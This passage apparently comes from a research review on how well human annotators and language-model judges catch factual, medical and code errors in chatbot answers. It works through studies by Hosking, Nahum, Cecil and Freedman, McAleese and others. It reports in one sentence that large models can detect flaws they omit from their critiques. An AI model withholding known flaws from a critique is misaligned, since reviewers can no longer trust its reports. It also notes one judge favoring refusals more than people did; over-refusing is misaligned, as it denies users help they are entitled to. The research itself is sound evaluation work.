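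A heavy penalty for refusals makes sense, because they give the user nothing to work with and are very easy to notice. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, annotators' agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. The coefficient for refusals therefore reflects almost entirely how much weight the scorers gave them, while the coefficient for factual errors also depends on how many errors the scorers noticed and how accurately the other group marked them.

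Annotators did not mark errors very accurately, even though they had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. In a later experiment with similar outputs, crowd annotators marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while Hosking and his co-authors found them in 20.3% of the answers they checked.

Some of the marks also reflected a general dislike of the answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different question. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements, yet annotators marked more factual errors in them. This habit could make factual errors look more important in the regression than they were, because the scorers would have disliked the same answers for other reasons.

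Almost every type of error was more strongly correlated with the overall scores of annotators who also marked errors than with the scores of annotators who did not. This fits the suspicion that asking people to look for errors makes them give errors more weight. But part of the difference could exist because each person's marks and scores reflected the same opinion of the answer.

### How missed labels distort the result

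Suppose 40% of answers contain an error, and an error always lowers the overall score by one point. If labellers catch 25% of the faulty answers and raise no false alarms, they label 10% of all answers as faulty. These answers lose one point on average.

The other 90% of answers carry no label, but a third of them contain an error that the labellers missed (30% of all answers out of 90%). They lose a third of a point on average. The regression compares the two groups and finds a difference of two thirds of a point, although the true penalty is a full point. In general, if a share q of answers contain errors and the labellers' recall is r,

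measured penalty / true penalty = (1 − q) / (1 − q·r).

With q = 0.4 and r = 0.25, this is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67%.

The figures from Hosking and colleagues' later experiment imply a smaller underestimate of the penalty. If 20.3% of answers contain factual errors and annotators correctly mark 4.3% of all answers, their recall is about 21%, and the measured penalty is 83% of the true one. An underestimate this small would not explain why refusals counted for so much more than factual errors.

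False alarms can distort the measured penalty more than missed errors do. With false alarms, the ratio of the measured penalty to the true one is the precision of the labels minus the share of unlabelled answers that contain errors. If half of the annotators' labels were wrong, the ratio would be 0.50 − 0.19, so the measured penalty would be only 31% of the true one. Hosking and colleagues did not publish the precision of the labels, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

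These calculations assume that scorers penalize labelled and unlabelled errors alike. That assumption will often fail, because the errors that labellers catch are probably the obvious ones, which scorers also catch. In the first example, suppose that scorers deduct one point for every labelled error and nothing for the others. Because of the missed labels, the regression would then estimate a penalty of one point, four times the actual average of a quarter of a point across all errors.

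Hosking and colleagues recruited both groups of annotators in the same way, so the scorers and the markers probably missed many of the same errors. The small coefficient for factual errors may therefore still overstate how much an average factual error lowers an answer's score. It would be closer to the effect of an obvious error.

### Principles extracted from preference data

Both regressions started from a list of properties the researchers had written. Other researchers have a program propose the properties, which might show whether people reward correctness without anyone assuming in advance that they do.

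Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, show a language model many pairs of answers, each with the recorded choice, and ask it for rules that would explain each choice, such as "choose the more polite answer". Their program then groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, either voting for an answer or declaring the rule irrelevant. The program keeps the rules whose votes best match the recorded choices, and by default discards any rule that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

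In one test, Findeis and colleagues made up 30 pairs of answers in which the choices followed three known rules, including one to prefer truthful answers to factually incorrect ones. They report that in tests of this kind, the extracted rules often closely matched the original rules. The method can therefore describe a preference for truth, at least when the language model can easily recognize the false answers.

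Findeis and colleagues also applied the method to human preference labels from Arena, PRISM and AlpacaEval, and published results for five rules, which favor length, numbered lists, definitive stances, vagueness and neutrality. The rule favoring a definitive stance without nuance matched 57% of the relevant choices on Arena and 49% on PRISM. None of the five rules concerns correctness, but the researchers picked them by hand as possible biases, so the lack of a correctness rule isn't evidence that people ignored errors.

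*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to find recurring differences between the embeddings of the two answers in each comparison. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A language model describes each difference in words, and a regression estimates how it affects people's choices. In seven preference datasets, the differences mostly concerned topic, tone, hedging, refusal and format. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and lists raised it by 19.

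These results had little chance of showing the effect of correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics or code, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. They also thought correctness might dominate people's choices on such questions, but did not test this. The closest example to a factual error is a chatbot's false claim that it can generate images. That claim lowered the win rate on Arena by about 3 points, too little to support a conclusion.

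Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied a similar method to judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They collected new verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared. The judges favored answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people slightly preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty. Claude was also more favorable to refusals than people were. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers here too, so the results do not show whether these newer judges penalize errors more than people do.

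Even with those questions left in, an extractor that can't check facts could miss a strong preference for correct answers. Suppose exactly one answer is wrong in 20% of pairs, and people always reject it. If the language model applying the rules recognizes only a quarter of these errors, it will mark the rule "prefer the correct answer" as relevant in only 5% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues' default threshold would then discard the rule, even though it decided people's choices in 20% of pairs.

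A rule about tone could easily survive in its place, because a model can judge tone without knowing any facts. On Arena, for example, the rule favoring overly general and vague answers matched only 27% of the relevant choices, so users picked the less vague answer about three times out of four. They may dislike vagueness. Or the more specific answers may have been correct more often, and the extractor described the only difference it could detect. Findeis and colleagues warn that a rule can match people's choices without being the reason for them.

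Correctness appears more often when researchers examine a language model's internal features instead of embeddings. *SparseRM* (2025) examines the features of a Gemma model that best separate preferred from rejected answers in TruthfulQA. Four of the top ten features concern whether statements are correct. This is unsurprising because TruthfulQA was built to test truthfulness, and it does not show how much correctness counts in ordinary preferences.

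*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists factual accuracy among the qualities reflected in features associated with human preference. GPT-4o described these features from passages that activated them. One published example is a feature for structured, analytical text about calculations, programming or mathematics. This feature could respond to text that looks like careful reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong.

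## When people and judges disagree about a fact, who is right?

When a judge marks a statement as false and an annotator has accepted it, either could be right. Unless experimenters planted the errors themselves, someone has to recheck the disputed statements to find out which, and several research groups have done so.

### How a second check measures the gap

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues ran an early check of this kind in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023). They were mainly studying how the stages of a chatbot's training affect its answers. They had used GPT-4 to count the factual errors in those answers and wanted to know whether its counts were reliable.

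Mitchell and colleagues took 100 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask about science, history and everyday life. They used Falcon-40B-instruct, an open model, to write the answers because, by GPT-4's count, about half of its answers contained a factual error. Crowd annotators on Prolific, who earned $15 to $18 an hour, counted the errors in each answer, and so did GPT-4. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to be critical and warned it that eloquent answers may still contain many inaccuracies. Since people and models may divide a text into facts differently, the researchers compared only whether each had found any error in an answer.

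The crowd and GPT-4 agreed on 61 of the 100 answers, compared with about 50 expected from random guessing. Mitchell and colleagues then examined 30 of the 39 disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 23 (77%).

These two results are enough to estimate how much more accurate GPT-4 was. Wherever the crowd and GPT-4 agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those answers add nothing to the difference between them. The whole difference comes from the disagreements:

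accuracy gap = disagreement rate × (share of disagreements where the judge is right − share where the people are right)

The gap in accuracy between GPT-4 and the crowd is 0.39 × (0.77 − 0.23) = 0.39 × 0.54 = 0.21, or 21 percentage points. If every shared verdict was correct, GPT-4 judged about 91% of the answers correctly and the crowd about 70%. Any wrong shared verdicts lower both figures equally, so the gap stays at 21 points.

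Because the 77% comes from only 30 cases, its standard error is 7.8 points. GPT-4's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 92%, and the gap from 9 to 33 points. The range is narrower for these 100 answers alone, because only nine disagreements went unexamined. The gap would be 7 points if the crowd was right about all nine and 25 points if GPT-4 was.

GPT-4 therefore does better than the crowd even in the worst case, provided that Mitchell and colleagues ruled correctly. They had some interest in the outcome, since their other results relied on GPT-4's counts, and they do not report ruling without seeing its verdicts. The gap also gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, so it does not show whether the crowd overlooked false statements or objected to true ones.

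### Ordinary crowd workers and carefully collected labels

The size and even the direction of the gap depend on who the people are. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied source inconsistencies in four published datasets. Each example pairs a source text with a second text and is labeled by whether the second is consistent with the first. They had four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2 and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral) label 160 examples from each dataset. They gave each model four differently worded prompts and averaged the results into a single verdict.

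Where this combined judge disagreed with the published label, two of the authors ruled on the example. They saw neither label and worked separately, then discussed their disagreements. In one example, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the second text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The published label was "inconsistent." The combined judge rated the second text consistent with 98% confidence, and the authors agreed.

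The gap formula gives a different result for each dataset:

| Dataset | Judge and label disagreed | Authors sided with the judge | Authors sided with the label | Judge's accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 13.2% | +8 points |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% | −1 point |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% | −6 points |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 16.3% | −10 points |

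The published labels were more accurate than the judge in three of the four datasets, although the difference for VitaminC was only two examples. Nahum and colleagues stress that many of the models' supposed mistakes are really mistakes in the labels. That is true of 46% of the disagreements, but the label was right in the other 54%. When the judge was more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the labels it disputed were wrong.

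The published labels came from annotators who had agreed fairly well, with a reported kappa of about 0.7 for both MNBM and VitaminC. To test ordinary crowd workers, Nahum and colleagues hired people on Mechanical Turk to label 400 of the same examples, three workers to each. They rejected clearly careless work and had those examples relabeled. Even so, the workers' kappa was 0.07, barely above chance, and their majority vote matched the corrected labels hardly better than random guessing.

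Adding more workers of this kind might not help much. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the published and the corrected labels. Workers who labelled more examples were more accurate, either because they improved with practice or because careless workers soon quit.

So GPT-4-generation judges did far better on this task than ordinary crowd workers and slightly worse than carefully collected labels. This fits Wu and Aji's finding that GPT-4 detected far more planted errors than the crowd but about as many minor errors as the experts.

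Second checks of this kind measure the gap better than they measure a judge's accuracy. Under the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. But Nahum and colleagues changed a label only when they agreed with the combined judge, which included GPT-4. The corrections could therefore raise the combined judge's score but never lower it, and any mistake it shared with the published labels still counted as correct.

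### Disagreements without a clear answer

Sometimes neither side is plainly wrong. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) describes a check on GPT-4 with web search, which rated claims that PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers had already rated. Two of the paper's authors re-examined 100 GPT-4 verdicts that differed from PolitiFact's. At first they agreed with each other on only 60. After discussing the rest, they decided that GPT-4 was wrong in 30 cases and not wrong in 55, and that the other 15 were uncertain or open to interpretation.

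PolitiFact was not necessarily wrong in those 55 cases, because GPT-4's verdict can be defensible without PolitiFact's rating being a mistake. These counts therefore do not fit into the gap formula. But scoring GPT-4 only against PolitiFact's ratings would have counted all 100 verdicts as errors.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found even more doubtful cases. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, each asking whether a document supports a statement, and ran four models on them. They kept the 344 examples in which at least one model disagreed with the published label and three further judges found its reasoning sound. Two authors then spent about four minutes examining each example. They concluded that the published label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159, nearly half, were ambiguous.

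In one ambiguous case, the document and the statement used different names for Manchester United, "United" and "Red Devils". Readers who can match the names, as the model could, would say that the document supports the statement, but other readers might reasonably say that it doesn't. Disagreements like this one reflect differences in background knowledge more than differences in how carefully each side reads.

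The count of 117 to 68 does not fairly compare people with models, because Seo and colleagues had already discarded the disagreements in which the model's reasoning looked weak. But bad labels can distort comparisons between judges. MiniCheck, a small model built for checking statements against documents, ranked second of nine models on the original examples but fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. They left the four models that had flagged the examples out of this ranking to avoid favoring them.

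Other disagreements are about what counts as an error. If a chatbot's answer includes a true detail that the short reference answer lacks, a judge looking for inconsistencies with the reference will flag the detail, while an annotator looking for factual errors will accept it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 900 short answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. For most combinations of judge and chatbot, asking whether an answer was factually correct, rather than whether the reference supported it, brought the judge's labels closer to the person's and reduced the share of remaining errors that were false alarms.

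Valjakka and colleagues also had a second person label 300 of the answers independently. The two people agreed with a kappa of 0.81, and overall the judges agreed with the first person substantially less. People can evidently label facts consistently when the answers are short, they have a reference answer and they may look things up. With long answers on specialist subjects, they have no reference answer, though they may still be able to look things up.

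### Medical answers, section by section

Cecil and Freedman tested people and a recent judge on long answers, counting missed errors and false alarms separately. The 541 chatbot answers respond to invented but realistic questions from patients and parents, such as whether a teenager's greasy stools mean that a treatment isn't working. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote 401 of the answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 when prompted to include a factual error.

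The first-pass annotators were six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical experts. They rated each answer as a whole, then went through its sections, about eight per answer, one by one. The students and researchers had to find at least one source per answer, but the medical experts could rely on what they knew. The guidelines told everyone to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate. The judge, GPT-5, received the question, one section and some of the surrounding text. Its prompt likewise said that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one.

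Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudication. The annotators had disagreed among themselves about 402 of them, and only the judge had flagged another 389. In 35 more, the chatbot's instructions implied a planted error that neither the annotators nor the judge had found. In the last eight, only the annotators had found an error.

Two separate groups recruited through Prolific then judged whether the sections contained errors. The 21 medical experts, paid $130 an hour, answered from their own knowledge. The 156 fact-checkers, paid $30 an hour, had to find a trustworthy source and quote from it. The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers found errors in 596.

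The table shows how closely a single first-pass annotator and the judge matched each group's rulings. It also gives the median of nine new runs each for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These runs did not influence the choice of sections.

| | Recall, medical experts' rulings | Precision, medical experts' rulings | Recall, fact-checkers' rulings | Precision, fact-checkers' rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
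| Single annotator | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 82% | 74% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | 59% | 83% | 65% | 81% |

The annotators were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed about four errors in five. The judge found three to four times as many errors as a single annotator, and its flags were at least as reliable. But the medical experts found errors in 173 sections that the judge had passed, so a developer who relied on the judge alone would miss errors that people had caught.

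Annotators with medical training did not find a larger share of the errors. Recall, measured against the medical experts' rulings, was 37% for the AI researchers, 22% for the students and 12% for the medical experts among the annotators. The three groups worked on different sections, so the comparison is rough. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the medical professionals may have relied more on background knowledge, since they did not have to look anything up. If so, part of the judge's lead over them is due to their way of working rather than a lack of knowledge.

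### Why the same judge can score 2% or 90%

The judge's precision was only 2% when measured against the sections on which all the annotators agreed, but a short calculation shows that this figure has little to do with false alarms.

Suppose two annotators each independently have a 21% chance of flagging an error. Both flag it in 4% of cases (0.21 × 0.21) and both miss it in 62% (0.79 × 0.79). In the other 33% they disagree, and a reference that requires unanimity drops the section. Such a reference lists about 14 errors as correct text for every error it records.

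An imaginary judge that never raises a false alarm and is equally likely to flag any error, whether or not people noticed it, would have a measured precision of 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.624), or about 7%. With three annotators per section, it would be about 2%. Real annotators tend to notice the same obvious errors, so the true figures would be less extreme. But a judge with no false alarms could still have a measured precision of roughly 2% against a reference built this way.

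Requiring unanimity works when annotators mostly make random mistakes in both directions, but it fails when nearly all of them err in the same direction, by overlooking problems.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

The 90% figure depends on rulings that are open to doubt, partly because the comments could sway the adjudicators. Cecil and Freedman recorded the medical experts' verdicts before and after the experts read the comments. The experts reported an error in 65% of their judgments before reading the comments and in about 85% afterward, so they recognized roughly three quarters of the errors without the comments' help.

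That share may be somewhat too high. The experts learned from the first question that some reviewers had noticed issues with the excerpt, and they could change their first verdict later.

In one case, a chatbot listed ulcerative colitis among the causes of greasy stools. A medical expert at first saw no error. After reading the judge's comment that the disease is limited to the colon and typically does not cause them, the expert wrote, "I was initially wrong, the reviewer is right." The comment seems to have supplied a relevant fact.

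The adjudicators also disagreed with one another. Two medical experts ruled on each of 114 sections and agreed on 81% of them, while two fact-checkers ruled on each of 203 sections and agreed on 67%. Most sections in the pool were faulty, so even careless adjudicators would often have agreed. The medical experts scored only 0.05 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Across the whole pool, medical experts agreed with fact-checkers on about 73% of rulings. GPT-5 agreed with the fact-checkers on 77%.

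Different methods explain some of these disagreements. One chatbot answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers, and an annotator objected. A fact-checker searched the websites of major clinics, found no mention of these effects and ruled the claim a fabrication. A medical expert ruled it correct because some people do have this complication.

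Another answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calorie intake, which the judge called an overstatement. The fact-checker found a children's hospital document that says many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than others. The medical expert thought the judge "might be a little off", since many children need two to three times the usual intake. Both adjudicators ruled against the section, which contained other errors, so the recorded label doesn't show that they disagreed about the calories.

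This random disagreement makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it does not explain why the judge outperformed the annotators by so much under both sets of rulings. Mismatched instructions could explain part of the gap. Under the guidelines, annotators did not have to verify references, and missing information was not listed as an error, yet the adjudicators sometimes counted both. Among the sections that the medical experts ruled faulty, 21% had a comment about a citation and 22% had one about missing information. If these were all different sections, the annotators had caught none of them, and Cecil and Freedman removed them all from the reference, the annotators' recall would rise from 21% to about 37%, still well below the judge's 71%.

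The judge also helped to choose the sections for adjudication, which gave it an advantage because the reference could include errors that it alone had found but not errors that only another judge would have found. The new runs in the table did not have this advantage, and their recall and precision were lower. New runs of GPT-5 probably flag many of the same sections as the original run, which keeps their recall high. Their precision may be too low, because nobody adjudicated their new flags, and each counts as a false alarm if the annotators had agreed that the section was correct. Gemini gives a more independent test because it is a different model, and its recall was about three times that of a single annotator.

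Errors that everyone missed do not affect this comparison much. They would lower the true recall of both the annotators and the original judge, but would not change the ratio between them.

These people were employees or collaborators of the researchers, not crowd workers paid to make quick comparisons. Most had some medical training, and they had instructions to examine every section. Crowd annotators who choose between two whole answers would probably find even fewer errors, but Cecil and Freedman did not test any.

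### The same check on another dataset

To test whether their annotators were unusually inattentive, Cecil and Freedman ran the same judge on MedExpert, a dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which experts had marked the faulty sentences. Medical experts recruited through Prolific then ruled on 124 sections where the judge and the published labels disagreed.

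In 65 of these sections, the judge reported an error that the MedExpert annotators had not marked. The adjudicators upheld 51 of these reports (78%). For example, one answer said that mild bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb. The judge reported this as an error, describing bleeding as a warning sign and a reason to contact a clinician, and the adjudicator agreed.

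In the other 59 sections, the MedExpert annotators had marked an error that the judge missed. The adjudicators upheld 32 of these, or 54%. They rejected, for example, an annotator's objection that a 20-week scan cannot detect every abnormality. The marked sentence described what a sonographer looks for in the scan and did not claim that the scan could detect every abnormality.

Both sides had therefore missed real errors, and the judge's objections were correct more often. The 78% does not measure how many errors MedExpert's annotators missed, because it covers only a selection of disputed sections. Cecil and Freedman warn against reading the result as an audit of MedExpert. They used a broader definition of error than the dataset's developers, who were concerned with harm to patients, and some of the 51 errors were minor or hardly medical.

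### Ratings of whole answers

The annotators rated each answer's overall accuracy from 1 to 3 before they examined the sections. Cecil and Freedman compared these ratings with the share of each answer's sections that turned out to contain an error. The correlation was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no relationship. Low ratings were rare, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation.

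Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average rating had at least one faulty section, and in several of them more than half of the sections were faulty. Among answers with one or two sections, all faulty, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

The annotators probably missed the errors when they rated the whole answers, rather than noticing and forgiving them. The scale measured only accuracy, and an answer with even a few errors was supposed to get a 2. Single annotators missed about four errors in five even when they went through the sections one at a time. People who give preference labels also judge whole answers, usually with less time and no instruction to think about accuracy first.

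## Which kinds of error do people overlook?

People who miss four out of five errors might be missing mostly trivial ones. They might also miss some kinds of error far more often than others because those kinds are harder to check.

### False details in mostly correct answers

Cecil and Freedman asked the medical experts who reviewed disputed sections of chatbot answers how serious the errors were. A major error would interfere with what the patient did or understood, and a minor one was too small to matter. Before they read anyone's comments, the experts reported a major error in 35% of cases, a minor one in 30%, and no error in 22%. In 12%, they said they would need to do some research first.

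Each of these sections had a pass from at least one annotator or the judge, usually from an annotator, so people do overlook errors that matter. But the 35% figure doesn't measure the share of major errors that people miss, because in many of these sections one annotator caught an error that another missed.

Some experts reported an error only after reading the comments. About three quarters of these errors were minor when the experts had at first seen nothing wrong, whereas about two thirds were major when they had said they needed to do research. Many of the serious errors therefore involved matters the experts knew they didn't know enough about. Crowd annotators without medical training may recognize less often when they don't know enough.

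The experts also sorted the comments by subject. The annotators had written 618 of them and the judge, GPT-5, had written 592. A comment could have more than one subject. Combining the three groups of annotators gives these shares:

| Subject of the comment | Annotators | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical information, such as a wrong symptom or an invented treatment | 31% | 48% |
| Numbers, such as a wrong dosage | 14% | 13% |
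| Citations | 27% | 16% |
| Missing information | 18% | 17% |
| Clarity | 26% | 36% |

The judge wrote about 280 comments on medical information, compared with about 190 from all the annotators together, even though most sections had at least two annotators. Much of the judge's lead therefore seems to come from ordinary medical claims in the body of the answer. The annotators wrote more comments on citations, about 160 compared with the judge's 95 or so. These are counts of comments, not of real errors, and several annotators may have commented on the same citation.

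Some false claims are hard to notice because they are almost entirely true. The annotators' guidelines give the example that normal body temperature is always 98.6°F. That is the usual figure, and only "always" is wrong. Similarly, one answer listed Kawasaki disease, a rare illness, among the common causes of a rash with fever. The disease does cause those symptoms, so a reader who checks only that will miss the error.

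In the MedExpert answers on pregnancy and mental health, the annotators and the judge tended to miss different kinds of error. Of the 51 sections with a confirmed error that only the judge had reported, 55% had a comment about medical information and 31% had one about clarity. Of the 32 sections with a confirmed error that only the dataset's annotators had marked, 31% had a comment about medical information and 62% had one about clarity. The samples are small, but chance alone would not easily produce the difference in clarity. The annotators seem to have been relatively good at noticing wording that could confuse a patient and relatively poor at noticing that a plainly worded medical claim was false.

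### Missing information and bad references

Bad citations and missing information were both common in the medical answers. The guidelines had not asked the annotators to look for either, but the annotators often commented on citations anyway. A reader has to click on a link to discover that it is dead, but doesn't need any knowledge of medicine.

Omissions are hard to notice for a different reason: the answer contains no false statement to catch. To spot an omission, a reader has to know what a good answer would have included. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a short answer is faulty or just short.

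Both problems are common outside medicine too. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) hired experts in seven subjects, including physics, history and law, to mark the errors in answers to 698 questions from Reddit. The experts had a degree in the subject or were studying for one, and had done well in a trial round. They compared a Reddit user's answer to each question with GPT-4's. Both kinds of answer scored well on factual accuracy and relevance but poorly on completeness and on the usefulness of their references and examples. GPT-4 sometimes made up web links. The experts still preferred GPT-4's answer in 81% of the comparisons.

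These scores include only the errors the experts marked, so they don't measure how many the experts overlooked. But they suggest that an annotator who looks only for false statements will miss many faults that specialists object to.

### Contradictions of a source text

The four datasets that Nahum and colleagues rechecked are a good test of whether people miss errors only because they lack knowledge. Each example shows a source text next to the text that is supposed to agree with it, so if lack of knowledge were the only cause, people should do well.

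Nahum and colleagues examined 640 published labels and found that 84 were wrong. Allowing for sampling error, they estimate that at least 3% of the labels in the full paraphrase dataset and 16% in the full dialogue dataset are wrong.

A wrong label is not necessarily an overlooked error. In 58% of the wrong labels, the annotators had reported an inconsistency that did not exist. That leaves about 35 inconsistent texts that they had passed, compared with about 356 that they had correctly marked. These counts imply

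recall = 356 / (356 + 35) = 91%

precision = 356 / (356 + 49) = 88%.

The true recall is probably somewhat lower, because the recheck could not find inconsistencies that both the annotators and the models had missed. Even so, these annotators overlooked few inconsistencies. Those who annotated the summaries and the dialogue had trained for the task in two pilot studies.

The workers whom Nahum and colleagues hired on Mechanical Turk did much worse than either these annotators or the judges. By majority vote, they called only 24% of the texts inconsistent, although about 61% were. Even if all those verdicts were right, the workers caught only about 40% of the inconsistent texts. The real figure is probably closer to a quarter, because their verdicts were little better than guesses.

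Many of these workers were evidently not trying. Nahum and colleagues asked for a short written explanation with each label and rejected 1,163 submissions, nearly half of the total, usually because the explanation was meaningless or the worker had pasted in part of the text. The poor results come from the labels of the workers who passed this filter, who spent an average of three minutes on each example.

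Crowd annotators also overlook errors that they could find just by reading, so a lack of knowledge cannot be the only reason they miss errors. Training, selection or better motivation seems to prevent many of these oversights.

Careful readers miss some inconsistencies too. Two of the authors rechecked the disputed examples and at first agreed on only 76%. When they discussed the rest, 69% of the changes went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one of them had spotted a problem the other had missed. The examples were harder than average, but both readers knew the task well and had good reason to read carefully.

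Nahum and colleagues found a similar pattern in SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5. When the crowd's rating differed by more than a point from that of a judge combining GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the experts' rating was usually closer to the judge's. This result is weaker evidence about errors because consistency with the article was only one of the four qualities that people rated.

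Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws that they would otherwise have missed. Some of the flaws had arisen naturally, in summaries by both models and people, and others were in summaries that people had written to mislead. These readers resembled the imaginary annotator Ana, who rarely notices an error but responds to it when someone points it out. The study also found signs that even large models can detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques, so a judge's written list of errors may omit some that it can detect.

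### Bugs in code

Code is useful for studying reasoning errors because a reviewer can run it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. They put each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, and checked its answers against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

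Misunderstanding the question was the most common fault, present in 54% of the wrong answers. Factual errors appeared in 36% and faulty code in 28%. One user asked how to use public and private access modifiers in C++, and ChatGPT explained the benefits of encapsulation instead. Such an answer may contain no false statement, so the "incorrect" category includes more than factual and reasoning errors.

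Of the code errors, 48% involved wrong logic and 39% involved a function or library that did not exist or did not do what ChatGPT claimed. Syntax errors were the rarest, at 2%, and are the easiest to notice because a computer rejects the code immediately. To find a logical error, a programmer usually has to work out what the code does or test it on a suitable example.

Kabir and colleagues then showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to each of several questions. The programmers rated both answers for correctness and other qualities and said which they preferred. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. They overlooked the incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

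The programmers also preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, but this doesn't show that they ignored errors. ChatGPT answered three of the study's eight questions correctly, so programmers who always chose its correct answers and never its wrong ones would have preferred it about 38% of the time. The interviews are more informative because some participants had preferred an incorrect answer, and they explained that it was comprehensive and well worded.

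The 39% is a rough estimate because the sample was small. The programmers each answered about five questions in 20 minutes, for a total of about 60 comparisons, and probably fewer than 40 of those included a wrong ChatGPT answer. Four minutes per question is also little time to test unfamiliar code. Kabir and colleagues did not ask a language model to judge the same answers, so their experiment shows that programmers overlook errors, but it does not show that language-model judges overlook fewer.

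McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) made that comparison at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The language models were ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that the researchers had trained to critique code.

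One task asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". The code looks reasonable and works on ordinary files. But CriticGPT found that a user could get around the check by naming another folder something like "/safedir2", which starts with the same characters.

In the main test, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code. CriticGPT had been trained on many bugs of this kind, but ChatGPT had not, and it still beat the contractors. The choice of bugs also worked against the models, because the contractors who inserted them were told to check that a model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

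McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' results. Most importantly, the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. Some also lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. Haste is a less likely explanation here than for crowd annotators, since the contractors took most of an hour.

A second test used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and a human rater had already noticed. This selection favoured people, because it left out every bug the raters had overlooked. Even so, contractors who did not know who had written the critiques preferred the models' critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. These ratings partly reflected style and general usefulness, so they do not show how many more bugs the models found.

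The models also reported many more nonexistent bugs than the contractors did, and raised more trivial complaints. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT but still much more than people. McAleese and colleagues found that recall and false alarms rose together. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one.

Contractors who started from one of CriticGPT's critiques wrote much more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and invented fewer. CriticGPT found most of the bugs in these joint reviews, and the contractors often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

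McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

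The gap between 24% and 6% probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped people find errors. CriticGPT had flagged the answers in the first group as suspicious, so they may have contained more errors to begin with. Persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have lowered some ratings. Still, the critiques led contractors to reject hundreds of answers that an earlier rater had considered perfect, and those earlier ratings had been used in ChatGPT's training.

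These results apply to short pieces of code, mostly in Python. Bugs that arise from several files interacting are harder to locate and explain, and McAleese and colleagues did not test them.

### Wrong steps in mathematics and argument

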